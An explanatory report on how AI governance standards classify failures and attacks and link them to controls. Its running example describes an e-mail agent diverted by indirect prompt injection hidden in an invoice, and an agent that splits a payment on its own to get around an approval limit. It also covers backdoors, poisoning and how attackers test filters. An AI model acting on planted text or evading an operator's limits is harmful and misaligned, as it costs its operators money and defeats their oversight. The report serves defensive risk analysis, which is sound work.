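# Failure taxonomies and threat models in AI governance standards, and how they connect to technical controls

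## What are failure taxonomies, threat models and controls, and who writes them?

A failure taxonomy is an ordered list of the ways a system can go wrong. A threat model describes who or what may cause harm, what access and abilities they would have, and what they would target. A control is a requirement in a standard that is meant to reduce a risk. Standards bodies, legislatures and AI companies publish documents that combine these for AI systems, sorting the possible failures and attacks and then setting out what an organisation has to do about them.

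Most of the vocabulary is older than the AI systems it now describes and comes from safety engineering and computer security. Safety engineers use "hazard" and "failure mode" to discuss harms such as fires and injuries. One definition of safety in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Computer security specialists use "threat" and "vulnerability" to discuss intruders and how they get in. AI standards use terms from both fields, sometimes within a paragraph, and the terms don't correspond exactly.

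### The terms, in one example

A small firm might use an e-mail assistant built around a language model, a program that reads and produces text. The software around the model feeds it incoming messages and web pages, keeps a memory of notes from day to day, and gives it tools to send mail and make payments from the firm's account. This makes the assistant an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools. When an employee tells it to deal with the week's invoices, it opens the mail, looks up the suppliers, answers their questions and pays them.

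One morning an ordinary-looking invoice arrives. Somewhere in the message is a passage meant for the assistant and not for any human reader, and it gives a new bank account for a familiar supplier. The assistant pays the stranger. (The name for this is indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in content that a model reads change what the model does.)

The hazard existed before the invoice came, because a program with the power to spend money was already reading text from strangers. In their 1999 Guide 51, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC defined a hazard as a "potential source of harm", wording that the drilling contractors' association reprints in IADC's *Hazard*. NIST's *Hazard*, a fire investigators' definition on a US government site, defines it as a condition with the potential for harm, which suits software better. A hazard differs from the risk it creates, which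 depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, as the engineers' association explains in IEEE's *Hazard*. The US Department of Energy is stricter. The nuclear safety rule quoted in DOE's *Hazard* identifies hazards without regard to how likely an accident is or what would reduce its consequences. Under that rule, the firm couldn't strike "reads text from strangers" off its list just because it had bought a good filter.

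A failure mode is a specific way in which a system stops doing what it should, whatever the cause. In the example, the failure mode is that the assistant pays an account the firm never chose. It could make the same payment without any attacker, after misreading a smudged digit on a scanned invoice. The closest security term is "weakness", which refers to a property of the system rather than the behaviour that results. One definition NIST lists for the term is a defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behaviour.

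A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody or something could exploit or trigger, roughly as NIST's *vulnerability* defines it. The assistant's vulnerability is that the model receives its employer's instructions and the stranger's text together and can't reliably tell which to obey. This can happen without a programming mistake. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, from the coordination centre for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as causes, along with defects. This matters a good deal for AI, where there is often no faulty line of code to patch. For a vulnerability to cause harm, there must also be an agent capable of exploiting it and a path to reach it, according to IEEE's *Vulnerability*. The path to an e-mail assistant is an inbox that anyone can write to.

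"Threat" has the least settled meaning of these terms. NIST's glossary, which collects definitions from across the agency's publications, lists more than twenty for it. In SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, a threat is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, individuals or the nation through a system, via unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. The invoice with the planted text fits that definition well enough, but the smudged digit fits badly, because the assistant had permission to pay and nobody broke in, leaked anything or blocked anything. SP 800-160, NIST's guide to engineering secure systems, defines a threat as a potential cause of unacceptable asset loss, which easily covers the smudged digit. In an older report, NISTIR 7435, the word means the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event,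 which most other people would call part of the risk. Some variation is fair, since these publications serve different readers, but it means two firms could each complete a "threat assessment" in good faith and one could leave out every accident.

A threat doesn't need a malicious actor either. One of NIST's definitions of *threat source* covers a situation that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability. A supplier's newsletter that ends "please forward this to all your colleagues" would trigger one if the assistant followed the request.

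A threat model specifies these things for one system. For the assistant, it might describe an outsider who knows the firm's address, can send any text, can't log in, and wants money. If the attacker had an employee's account instead, most of the analysis would have to be redone. NIST also includes the defender, defining *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system. A full *risk assessment*, as NIST defines it, covers the threats, the vulnerabilities, and the controls planned or already in place. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

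Lecture notes from a Brooklyn College computing course, *Information Security*, define a "control" as an action or tool that removes or reduces a vulnerability, and many practitioners use the word that way. But it is useful to separate a requirement from the mechanism that carries it out. The control is the requirement, such as "A person must authorise any payment to a new account". The technical safeguard is the mechanism in the running system that carries it out, in this case an approval gate, which stops the system from proceeding until a person authorises the action. A firm can easily have one without the other. If the rule exists only in the staff handbook, nothing makes the assistant follow it. If the gate exists only because a programmer chose to add it, the next update may remove it without breaking any rule. "AI control" is also the name of a research field concerned with getting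 useful work out of models that may be working against their operators, but the standards use "control" in an unrelated sense.

### From a scenario to evidence

The terms form a chain that starts with a scenario, such as planted text in an invoice diverting a payment. Somebody then classifies the scenario, here as indirect prompt injection, so the firm can look up what others know about it. The class points to one or more controls, such as "least privilege" in SP 800-53, which limits each user, and each program acting for a user, to the access the task requires. The firm's engineers turn the control into technical safeguards, perhaps by giving the assistant credentials that can prepare a payment to a new account but cannot release it. The last step is assurance evidence, which consists of the logs, test results and records that let an outsider judge whether the control works. This could include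 a log that matches every released payment to a named approver, and the results of a test in which the firm's staff planted instructions and counted the payments that got through.

Each step can fail while the others look fine. Suppose the firm classifies the scenario as "employee error" because an employee gave the assistant the invoices without reading them first. The firm will then choose training as its control, the engineers will build no technical control, and the evidence will be a complete set of attendance sheets.

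### Three directions of threat

Much of the confusion in AI governance documents arises because they don't always distinguish between harm done to an AI system, harm people do with it, and harm the system itself causes.

In an attack on an AI system, the system is the victim, at least at first. Computer security ordinarily deals with such attacks, and its three goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. An outsider might get the assistant to reveal the firm's mail, write a false note into its memory, or flood it with requests until it stops answering. Harmful use by people can come from inside the firm, as when an employee asks the assistant to write two hundred convincing fake invoices and send them out. The employee has logged in properly, nobody has stolen anything, and every permission check passes. Harmful action by the system itself requires neither an attacker nor a harmful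 request. For example, the assistant might find that large payments wait for approval and, without being asked, split one into several small ones to get an invoice settled by Friday.

The direction of a threat determines who the adversary is, and therefore which safeguards can work. An approval gate works fairly well against planted instructions, because an honest manager has to approve the payment before the attacker gets the money. It may also catch the assistant that splits payments, if the engineers did not leave the limit for the assistant to interpret. It is useless against the employee with the fake invoices if that employee is the one who approves them. A single event can also change direction. Planted text begins as an attack on the system and ends with the system acting against the organization that uses it, so two careful people could classify it differently.

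Official documents often cover more than one direction of threat without separating them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security, which President Trump signed in June 2026, frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. The order therefore covers both attacks on AI and attacks that use it. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also combines different threats. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *What's In A Name?* (2026), the first of its four layers puts two kinds of internal control under one heading. Companies are to monitor what their models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, where much of the worry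 is about the people who might use them. They are also to make sure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, where the worry is the model itself. A company could be good at one of these and poor at the other, and a statement that its "internal controls" work would not show which.

### Five kinds of document

The authors of these documents have very different powers. The table gives one example of each kind.

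| Kind | Example | Author | What it contains | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | NIST AI 100-2e2025, on attacks against machine learning | NIST | Names and classes of attack, with known mitigations | Nobody |
| Management-system standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work: policy, roles, risk assessment, internal audit | Organisations that seek certification or accept it in a contract |
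| Control catalogue | SP 800-53 | NIST | Numbered security and privacy controls to select from | US federal agencies, for their own systems; voluntary for others |
| Law | EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council of the EU | Duties that vary with the use and type of system, backed by fines | Companies and public bodies within its scope |
| Company safety framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Safeguards that depend on how dangerous a model's abilities are | Anthropic, by its own undertaking |

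The taxonomy would give the firm with the e-mail assistant a name for the attack and some idea of what others have tried against it, but the firm could adopt all its terms without changing anything else. With an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the firm could show customers that somebody there is responsible for the payment risk and reviews it on a schedule. The certificate covers how the firm manages itself and is not a test result for the assistant. The control catalogue, SP 800-53, comes closest to a list of engineering tasks, although NIST wrote most of it for ordinary information systems and is only now preparing overlays, which select and adapt its controls for AI.

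The law has the most force but adds little here. The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for particular uses apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, that does not include paying a supplier's invoice. The firm is not a party to the company framework, which a model developer writes about its own models and can rewrite. Such frameworks mostly address harms far larger than a misdirected payment.

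Voluntary commitments may become binding in ways the table doesn't show. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes several ways this could happen to a promise such as the Joint Commitment. Regulators or private parties might sue a company that breaks its promise for deceptive practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what US public companies tell investors, might treat a departure from a public commitment as a material misrepresentation. Customers may copy the terms into their contracts, courts and insurers may come to treat them as ordinary reasonable care, and legislators may use them as a first draft of legislation. Some of these routes could affect companies that never signed. The firm made this forecast when the commitment was a month old, and law firms tend to predict liability. But its reasoning isn't specific to the Joint Commitment, and much of it would apply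 equally to a company's published safety framework.

### "AI" and "SI" in US documents

Readers of the American documents will now meet a second vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the full text. Section 2(a) requires executive departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, to the maximum extent the law permits. Under section 2(b), they need not change regulations, contracts or other documents they have already issued.

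Section 3 of the order uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* paraphrases the statutory definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, which would include a spam filter. Writers on AI safety have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, and readers who assume that meaning in a federal document will misunderstand it. The president's science adviser has 60 days from the order, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition. As Arnold & Porter note, only Congress can enact it, and the order itself puts no obligations on private parties.

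NIST applied the order to its overlay project on 20 October 2026. It renamed Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) but kept the titles of earlier publications, according to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project page uses both terms for now. It lists a use case called "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI", but the outline it offers for download has "Predictive AI" in the title, so a search for only one of the terms will miss some material. Mondaq also carries a warning that federal wording may diverge from international standards, state laws and company compliance programmes, all of which still use "AI". This report also keeps "AI", as do the statute, the EU's law and the titles of NIST's earlier publications.

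## How do the frameworks classify failures that nobody intends?

Suppose the e-mail assistant receives a poorly scanned invoice, reads a 3 in the account number as an 8, and pays a stranger. There is no attacker, and nobody at the firm intended to pay that account. The frameworks classify such failures mainly by their cause, the life-cycle stage at which they arise, the property the system loses, and the kind of harm that follows.

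Each axis helps with a different decision. The firm has to know the cause before it can choose what to change. The life-cycle stage (design, training, testing, deployment or daily use) helps it work out who could have caught the problem, and when. Engineers can turn a lost property, such as reliability, into a test. The kind of harm affects how urgent the matter is, who must be told, and sometimes which law applies. For the misread digit, the cause might be a model that handles poor scans badly, the stage might be daily use, the lost property might be reliability, and the harm might be lost money. Few frameworks separate the axes. Several put causes, properties and harms into one list, so one event can fit several entries.

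### What counts as unintended

An early attempt to separate accidents from attacks came from Microsoft. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard listed eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary is trying to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones. The six were:

- reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted
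- side effects, where it damages its surroundings while pursuing its goal
- distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training
- natural adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs that happen to fool the model
- common corruptions, such as blur, tilt and noise
- incomplete testing under realistic conditions

The misread digit is a common corruption. Microsoft has since published a separate taxonomy for agents, and NIST covers attacks in AI 100-2.

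The distinction between intentional and unintentional failures is harder to apply when the system pursues a goal. On the 2019 list, when the assistant splits a large payment to get an invoice settled by Friday, the failure is reward hacking, or something close to it, and so unintentional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the home page of a large database of AI risks, defines an intentional risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and the goal can be the AI's. The assistant expected to meet the deadline by splitting the payment, so a coder could reasonably call the failure intentional, even though nobody at the firm intended it.

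*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, avoids this problem by defining an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The split payments would probably qualify. A payment that followed planted text in an invoice would not, because the agencies treat prompt injection as an instruction. This test seems like an improvement, since an investigator can search the logs for an instruction but has no good way to look up an intention. The misread digit is harder to classify. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example, but the assistant had permission to pay and didn't get around any rule. They wrote the definition mainly for developers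 who train and test highly capable agents, not with scanning errors in mind.

NIST may make a related distinction in its general guidance on incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice sent on 2 November, divides incidents the same way. The second part would cover both the misread digit and the employee who has the assistant write fake invoices, so firms would still have to separate accidents from misconduct themselves.

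### Sorting by cause and by stage

An annex to ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 guidance on AI risk management, lists seven groups of risk sources: the complexity of the environment, lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, sources specific to machine learning (such as poor data), hardware problems, life-cycle problems, and the readiness of the technology.

At least three of these sources contributed to the misread digit. The environment is complex because suppliers send invoices in every condition. The training data may have included too few bad scans. The firm also automated the whole process, so the assistant could read a number and release money without anyone checking. The firm probably can't retrain a model it rents, but it can reduce the automation right away, so that a misread digit has to be corrected but loses the firm no money. A list of sources is useful because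 a single failure often has several causes, and the firm can remove only some of them.

The MIT repository's causal taxonomy is much coarser. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each criterion has an "other" option for unclear cases. The misread digit is classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

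The timing answer records when the risk occurs, which can be long after somebody made the mistake behind it. If the firm tested the assistant only on clean documents, its chance to prevent the payment was before deployment, and "post-deployment" would point a reader to the wrong team. ISO/IEC 23894 handles this better, with another annex that relates risk management to each stage of the system's life.

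### Sorting by lost property

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide from January 2023, describes what a trustworthy system should be like, so a failure shows up as the loss of one of the characteristics. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists seven:

- valid and reliable: the system does its intended job and keeps doing it
- safe
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from trouble
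- accountable and transparent: people can find out what happened, and somebody answers for it
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The misread digit is a loss of validity and reliability, which NIST treats as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. This classification suggests a direct test, which is to give the assistant five hundred bad scans and count the wrong account numbers. It doesn't measure how much the errors matter, because an assistant that misreads one number in a hundred is equally unreliable whether it is paying suppliers or sorting old receipts.

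The characteristics can also conflict, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) tells organisations to balance them but leaves the specific choices to each organisation. For example, if the firm keeps a full log of every message the assistant reads, it can trace a wrong payment more easily, but it also holds a second copy of everyone's correspondence.

### Lists of risks and harms

In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. *NIST AI 600-1* lists twelve risks of different kinds. Three concern what a model might produce or help somebody obtain: information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; and obscene, degrading or abusive content. "Confabulation" is NIST's word for false statements that a model makes with confidence. Data privacy, intellectual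 property, environmental impacts, and harmful bias and homogenization are closer to kinds of harm. "Information integrity" concerns the spread of false or misleading material, and "information security" covers both easier hacking and new openings for attackers. The last two concern arrangements around the model: "human-AI configuration", which includes people trusting a system too much, and "value chain and component integration", which covers parts that come from suppliers.

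The misread digit could go under three of the twelve risks in NIST AI 600-1. The assistant confidently produced a false number, which is roughly confabulation. If a manager approved the payment without looking, the failure also belongs to human-AI configuration. If the error began in a supplier's text-recognition component, it is a value-chain problem. The firm would respond differently to each (a check against the supplier's record, a better approval screen, a call to the component's supplier). AI 600-1 works as a checklist, because a firm that goes through all twelve risks is unlikely to forget a whole area, but it needs a second set of labels to classify failures. NIST names four dimensions along which generative AI risks can vary (life-cycle stage, scope, source and time scale), but it doesn't place each of the twelve along them.

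The MIT AI Risk Repository is an attempt to combine all such lists. Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, counts 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks as of March 2026. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) had counted just over 1,600 from 65 the previous December. The entries are taken from documents, and two frameworks that both discuss bias can each supply one, so the growth reflects how much people are writing about AI risk and doesn't measure how often anything goes wrong. The repository's domain taxonomy sorts the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

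| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; system vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
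| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental | Centralised power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

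The domains are only partly a classification by effect, although Slattery describes them that way. "Malicious actors" is a cause, and "lack of capability or robustness", where the misread digit belongs, is a property of the system. The lost money has no domain of its own. A shared list is still useful for comparing documents, and researchers have used it for that. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the MIT group worked with CSET to map more than 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks, actors and life-cycle stages.

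### Whether NIST has revised its lists

NIST says on its *AI Risk Management Framework* project page that it is revising version 1.0 of the AI RMF, but it does not appear to have released the revision. The page has only the July 2024 version of AI 600-1. The main news from 2026 is a concept note, dated 7 April, for a new profile on critical infrastructure. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name.

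The revision will probably change the categories. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF, as NIST notes beside its executive summary. The instruction doesn't mention AI 600-1, but three of that profile's twelve risks are close to those subjects: information integrity, harmful bias and homogenization, and environmental impacts. NIST could keep, rename or drop them. A firm whose risk register copies NIST's headings should probably keep its own definitions too, because changing a heading won't stop an assistant from treating some suppliers unfairly.

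### Ranking failures: FMEA

The classifications above give a firm names for its failures but no order in which to deal with them. Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for that. The US military wrote down an early version in 1949, and carmakers later made it routine. A team goes through a system part by part, lists the ways each part could fail, and traces the effects. In the common scored version it then gives each failure mode three marks from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection runs in the direction people don't expect: a 10 means the firm would almost certainly miss the failure until the harm was done. The team multiplies the three into a risk priority number:

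priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the highest score. Here is part of a worksheet for the e-mail assistant, with invented scores.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one supplier's prices to another | 7 | 3 | 8 | 168 |
| Pays an account nobody at the firm chose | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
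| Files an invoice under the wrong month | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

Leaked prices are in the first row because the detection score accounts for how unlikely the firm is to notice them. The method does well here, since few people would have guessed that this failure belonged at the top.

The other two rows show the flaw. A payment to a stranger (9 × 2 × 5) and a misfiled invoice (3 × 6 × 5) both score 90, so they get the same priority. If the wrong payment loses $200,000 once every ten years, it costs the firm an average of $20,000 a year, while a misfiled invoice that takes up $50 of staff time every month costs $600 a year. The average also leaves out the possibility that a small firm might not survive losing $200,000 at once.

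The scores are ranks, so multiplying them can mislead. A 6 for occurrence means only that a failure happens more often than one scored 5, but multiplication treats it as happening three times as often as one scored 2. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores, 21 give a priority number of exactly 90, and their severities range from 1 to 10. The American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, replaced the priority number in their joint 2019 handbook with a table of action priorities that gives severity the most weight. A small firm could more simply deal first with every failure scored 9 or 10 for severity, whatever its priority number.

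Occurrence is also the hardest score to defend for a language model. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but the assistant's error rate depends on what suppliers send, and it may change overnight when the model's developer releases an update. An occurrence score of 2 in March could be a 5 by June even if nobody at the firm changed anything.

### Failures in which every part works

FMEA begins with a part that fails. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is for accidents in which every part may be doing what its designers specified. An analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who controls what: at the firm, the manager instructs the assistant, the assistant requests payments, and an approval gate releases them or holds them back. For each action on the diagram, the analyst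 then looks for four ways it could be unsafe. For "release payment", these would be:

- nobody releases a payment that is due, and the supplier stops deliveries
- the gate releases a payment to an account that no person has verified
- the release comes too early, before the goods arrive
- a standing payment continues after the contract has ended

In the last step, the analyst works out how each could come about. For the payment to an unverified account, suppose the gate stops any payment to an account that isn't in the supplier records, but the firm routinely lets the assistant update those records. The assistant misreads the digit, updates the record, and requests the payment. The gate finds that the account matches the record and releases the money.

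The gate worked as designed. In an FMEA, the team would consider the gate failing to stop an unknown account, correctly judge that this is rare, and give it a low score. A good team might still notice the shared record, but the worksheet doesn't direct them to it. STPA produces the requirement that the assistant must not be able to change the records the gate relies on. No single part could satisfy this requirement alone.

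*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. An AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues call the model's error ordinary and blame the severity on the surrounding procedure, which did not require a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response. A better detector would make such events rarer, but a confirmation step would also protect students when the detector is wrong.

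STPA's drawbacks are that it yields a long, unranked list of requirements and requires the analyst to know how the organisation really works, including who edits which records. A firm could reasonably use STPA to find the dangerous interactions and then rank them by severity.

### Do different people choose the same category?

All of this assumes that two people looking at the same incident would classify it alike. Researchers check by having coders label incidents independently and comparing the results. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people guessing among a few categories will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

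κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coders who agree on 80% of cases when chance would produce 50% agreement get a kappa of 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two coders. By a common convention, results above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and those between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones.

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and measured agreement between coders on a random 150 of them. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Kappa was 0.58 for a flag marking a plausible worst case. They treat their findings about failure modes as provisional, which is appropriate for an alpha of 0.67. The coders had the most trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use, which again depends on intention, and a breach of a setting's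 norms from a breach of governance rules. The coding rules may have made agreement harder by allowing only one primary failure mode per incident. The coders therefore recorded the school's missing confirmation step only as a contributing factor, with a reliability failure as the primary mode.

High average agreement between coders can hide low agreement on one category. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) reports an average alpha of 0.94 between two coders working on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. For AI in recruitment, alpha was 0.43, because one coder filed dismissals decided by AI under recruitment and the other filed them under supervision. One more line in the coding instructions could have prevented this disagreement.

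Agreement looks better for narrow technical faults. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 incidents in the services that run AI models into four root causes, such as infrastructure failures and configuration failures. A second labelling of 31 of these incidents matched the first about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between the author and one outside engineer, but they labelled only 20 incidents, so the true disagreement rate could still be about 14%. The engineer also flagged some cases as ambiguous, including invented legal citations, which could be labelled by their mechanism (a model's false output) or their consequence (legal liability).

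When coders could choose several tags for each incident, their choices overlapped but were not identical. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents, three coders tagged five incidents. The average Jaccard index, the share of tags used that the coders had in common, was 0.71. Five incidents are too few to support much more than this general finding.

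For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two coders catalogued deliberate attacks on AI agents. When both had recorded the same attack, they agreed on its class 78.62% of the time (kappa 0.75). They agreed only 40.91% of the time (kappa 0.37) on the safeguard's enforcement target, which is roughly where in the system the protection should act. These figures leave out some disagreement, because one coder found 280 attacks and the other 251, and the comparison excluded attacks that only one of them had recorded. If the same pattern holds for accidents, two firms could classify a mistaken payment the same way but put their safeguards in different places.

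None of these studies had independent coders classify the same incidents using the categories of the AI RMF, AI 600-1, ISO/IEC 23894 or the MIT repository, and no published study seems to have done so.

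## How do they classify attackers and attacks?

Badly scanned invoices fool the e-mail assistant at a fairly steady rate, which the firm can measure. That rate is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can send twenty versions of a fake invoice, notice which one brings in money, and send that one to a hundred other firms. Classifications of attacks therefore cover the fault and also the attacker's goals, access, and knowledge of the system.

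NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. The taxonomy is intended as a common vocabulary for later standards.

### The five axes of NIST AI 100-2

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five axes. For the invoice with the planted bank account, they work out like this:

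- system type: the assistant is generative AI, as opposed to predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, as a spam filter does.
- life-cycle stage: the planted text arrives in deployment, long after anyone trained the model.
- the attacker's goal: the sender wants to break the system's integrity, so that it works for somebody other than the firm.
- the attacker's capabilities and access: the sender controls one document that the model will read, but can't log in or alter the model.
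- the attacker's knowledge: the sender knows very little, perhaps only that some program reads the firm's invoices.

The last two axes, capabilities and knowledge, are easy to confuse. Capabilities are what an attacker can change or use. Vassilev and colleagues list six for predictive systems. The first four are control of some training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs in deployment. The fifth is the ability to send queries, and the sixth, "label limit", marks attacks where the attacker can't alter the labels on the training data. Knowledge is what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and uses it as any customer would. A gray-box attacker knows some of what a white-box attacker knows, for example the design but not the parameters.

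A backdoor attack illustrates why capabilities matter to a defender. The attacker slips examples into the training data that teach a model to misbehave whenever it meets a certain pattern, then puts that pattern into an input months later. Most attacks on predictive systems need control of the training data or of the later inputs. This one usually needs both, so a firm that closes off either has stopped it. (An attacker who controls the source code has another way in.)

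An attacker's knowledge matters most when somebody tests a safeguard. Suppose a firm buys a filter for planted instructions, and its staff try to get past it without knowing how it works. This tests the filter against black-box attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues call the most practical kind, so the result is useful. But an attacker who has bought and studied the same filter may do much better. The white-box category includes attackers who know which defences are in place. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that most defences are based on experience rather than proof.

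### One technique, several kinds of harm

The taxonomy groups attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. The headings for predictive systems are availability, integrity and privacy, and generative systems have a fourth, misuse. Supply-chain attacks have a separate heading under both.

| Class | What the attacker achieves | Example with the e-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Other people can't get timely, reliable service | A flood of long messages keeps it from reaching the real invoices |
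| Integrity | The system does what the attacker wants instead of its job | It pays a stranger |
| Privacy | Restricted information gets out | It forwards a supplier's price list |
| Misuse | The system gives help that its developer tried to block | A user talks it into writing a convincing fraud |
| Supply chain | A component is already compromised when it arrives | The firm installs a model that somebody has tampered with |

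Vassilev and colleagues note that their field uses "privacy" for theft of the model's own parameters as well as for leaks of people's data. Computer security specialists would call this "confidentiality". The supply-chain class differs from the other four because it describes how the attacker gets in, not what happens next. A tampered model could stop working, send money to strangers or leak mail.

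The index at the front of the report gives each attack a number. Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Indirect prompt injection, the kind in the invoice, has its own number (NISTAML.015) and appears under the first three but not misuse. That makes sense, because the user is the attacker in misuse but usually a victim in an indirect injection.

So a firm that writes "prompt injection" in its risk register has named a technique but not the harm it could cause. Safeguards differ by harm. An approval gate on payments may stop planted text from diverting money, but it won't stop the assistant from being tricked into sending out the price list, because that involves no payment. The register needs at least three lines, one for each harm, and the firm might find that it has safeguards for only one.

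Prompt injection has the same number in all four classes, but model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has different numbers under availability, integrity and supply chain. An analyst who searches incident records by a single number would therefore find all the prompt injections but only some of the model poisoning. The project page for Vassilev and colleagues' report also lists an error, identified in June 2025, on the first page of the index. That page includes the availability entry for prompt injection, while the integrity, privacy and misuse entries are on the next page. Anyone who copies the numbers should check NIST's list of planned corrections.

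AI 100-2 leaves out flaws that cause trouble without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. This excludes both the misread digit and the assistant that splits a payment to meet a deadline. AI 100-2 also leaves ordinary computer attacks to older taxonomies, so it doesn't cover a thief who steals an employee's password and tells the assistant to pay him. The employee who asks for fake invoices is a borderline case, because the misuse class is about getting around a developer's restrictions, and if the model simply agrees to help, the employee hasn't got around any.

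### The attacks named in EU law

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act turns a similar vocabulary into a legal duty, though only for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants. Such systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article then names what the technical measures must address, where appropriate:

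- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The measures have to cover prevention, detection, response, resolution and control, so a provider that uses a filter also needs a plan for when the filter fails.

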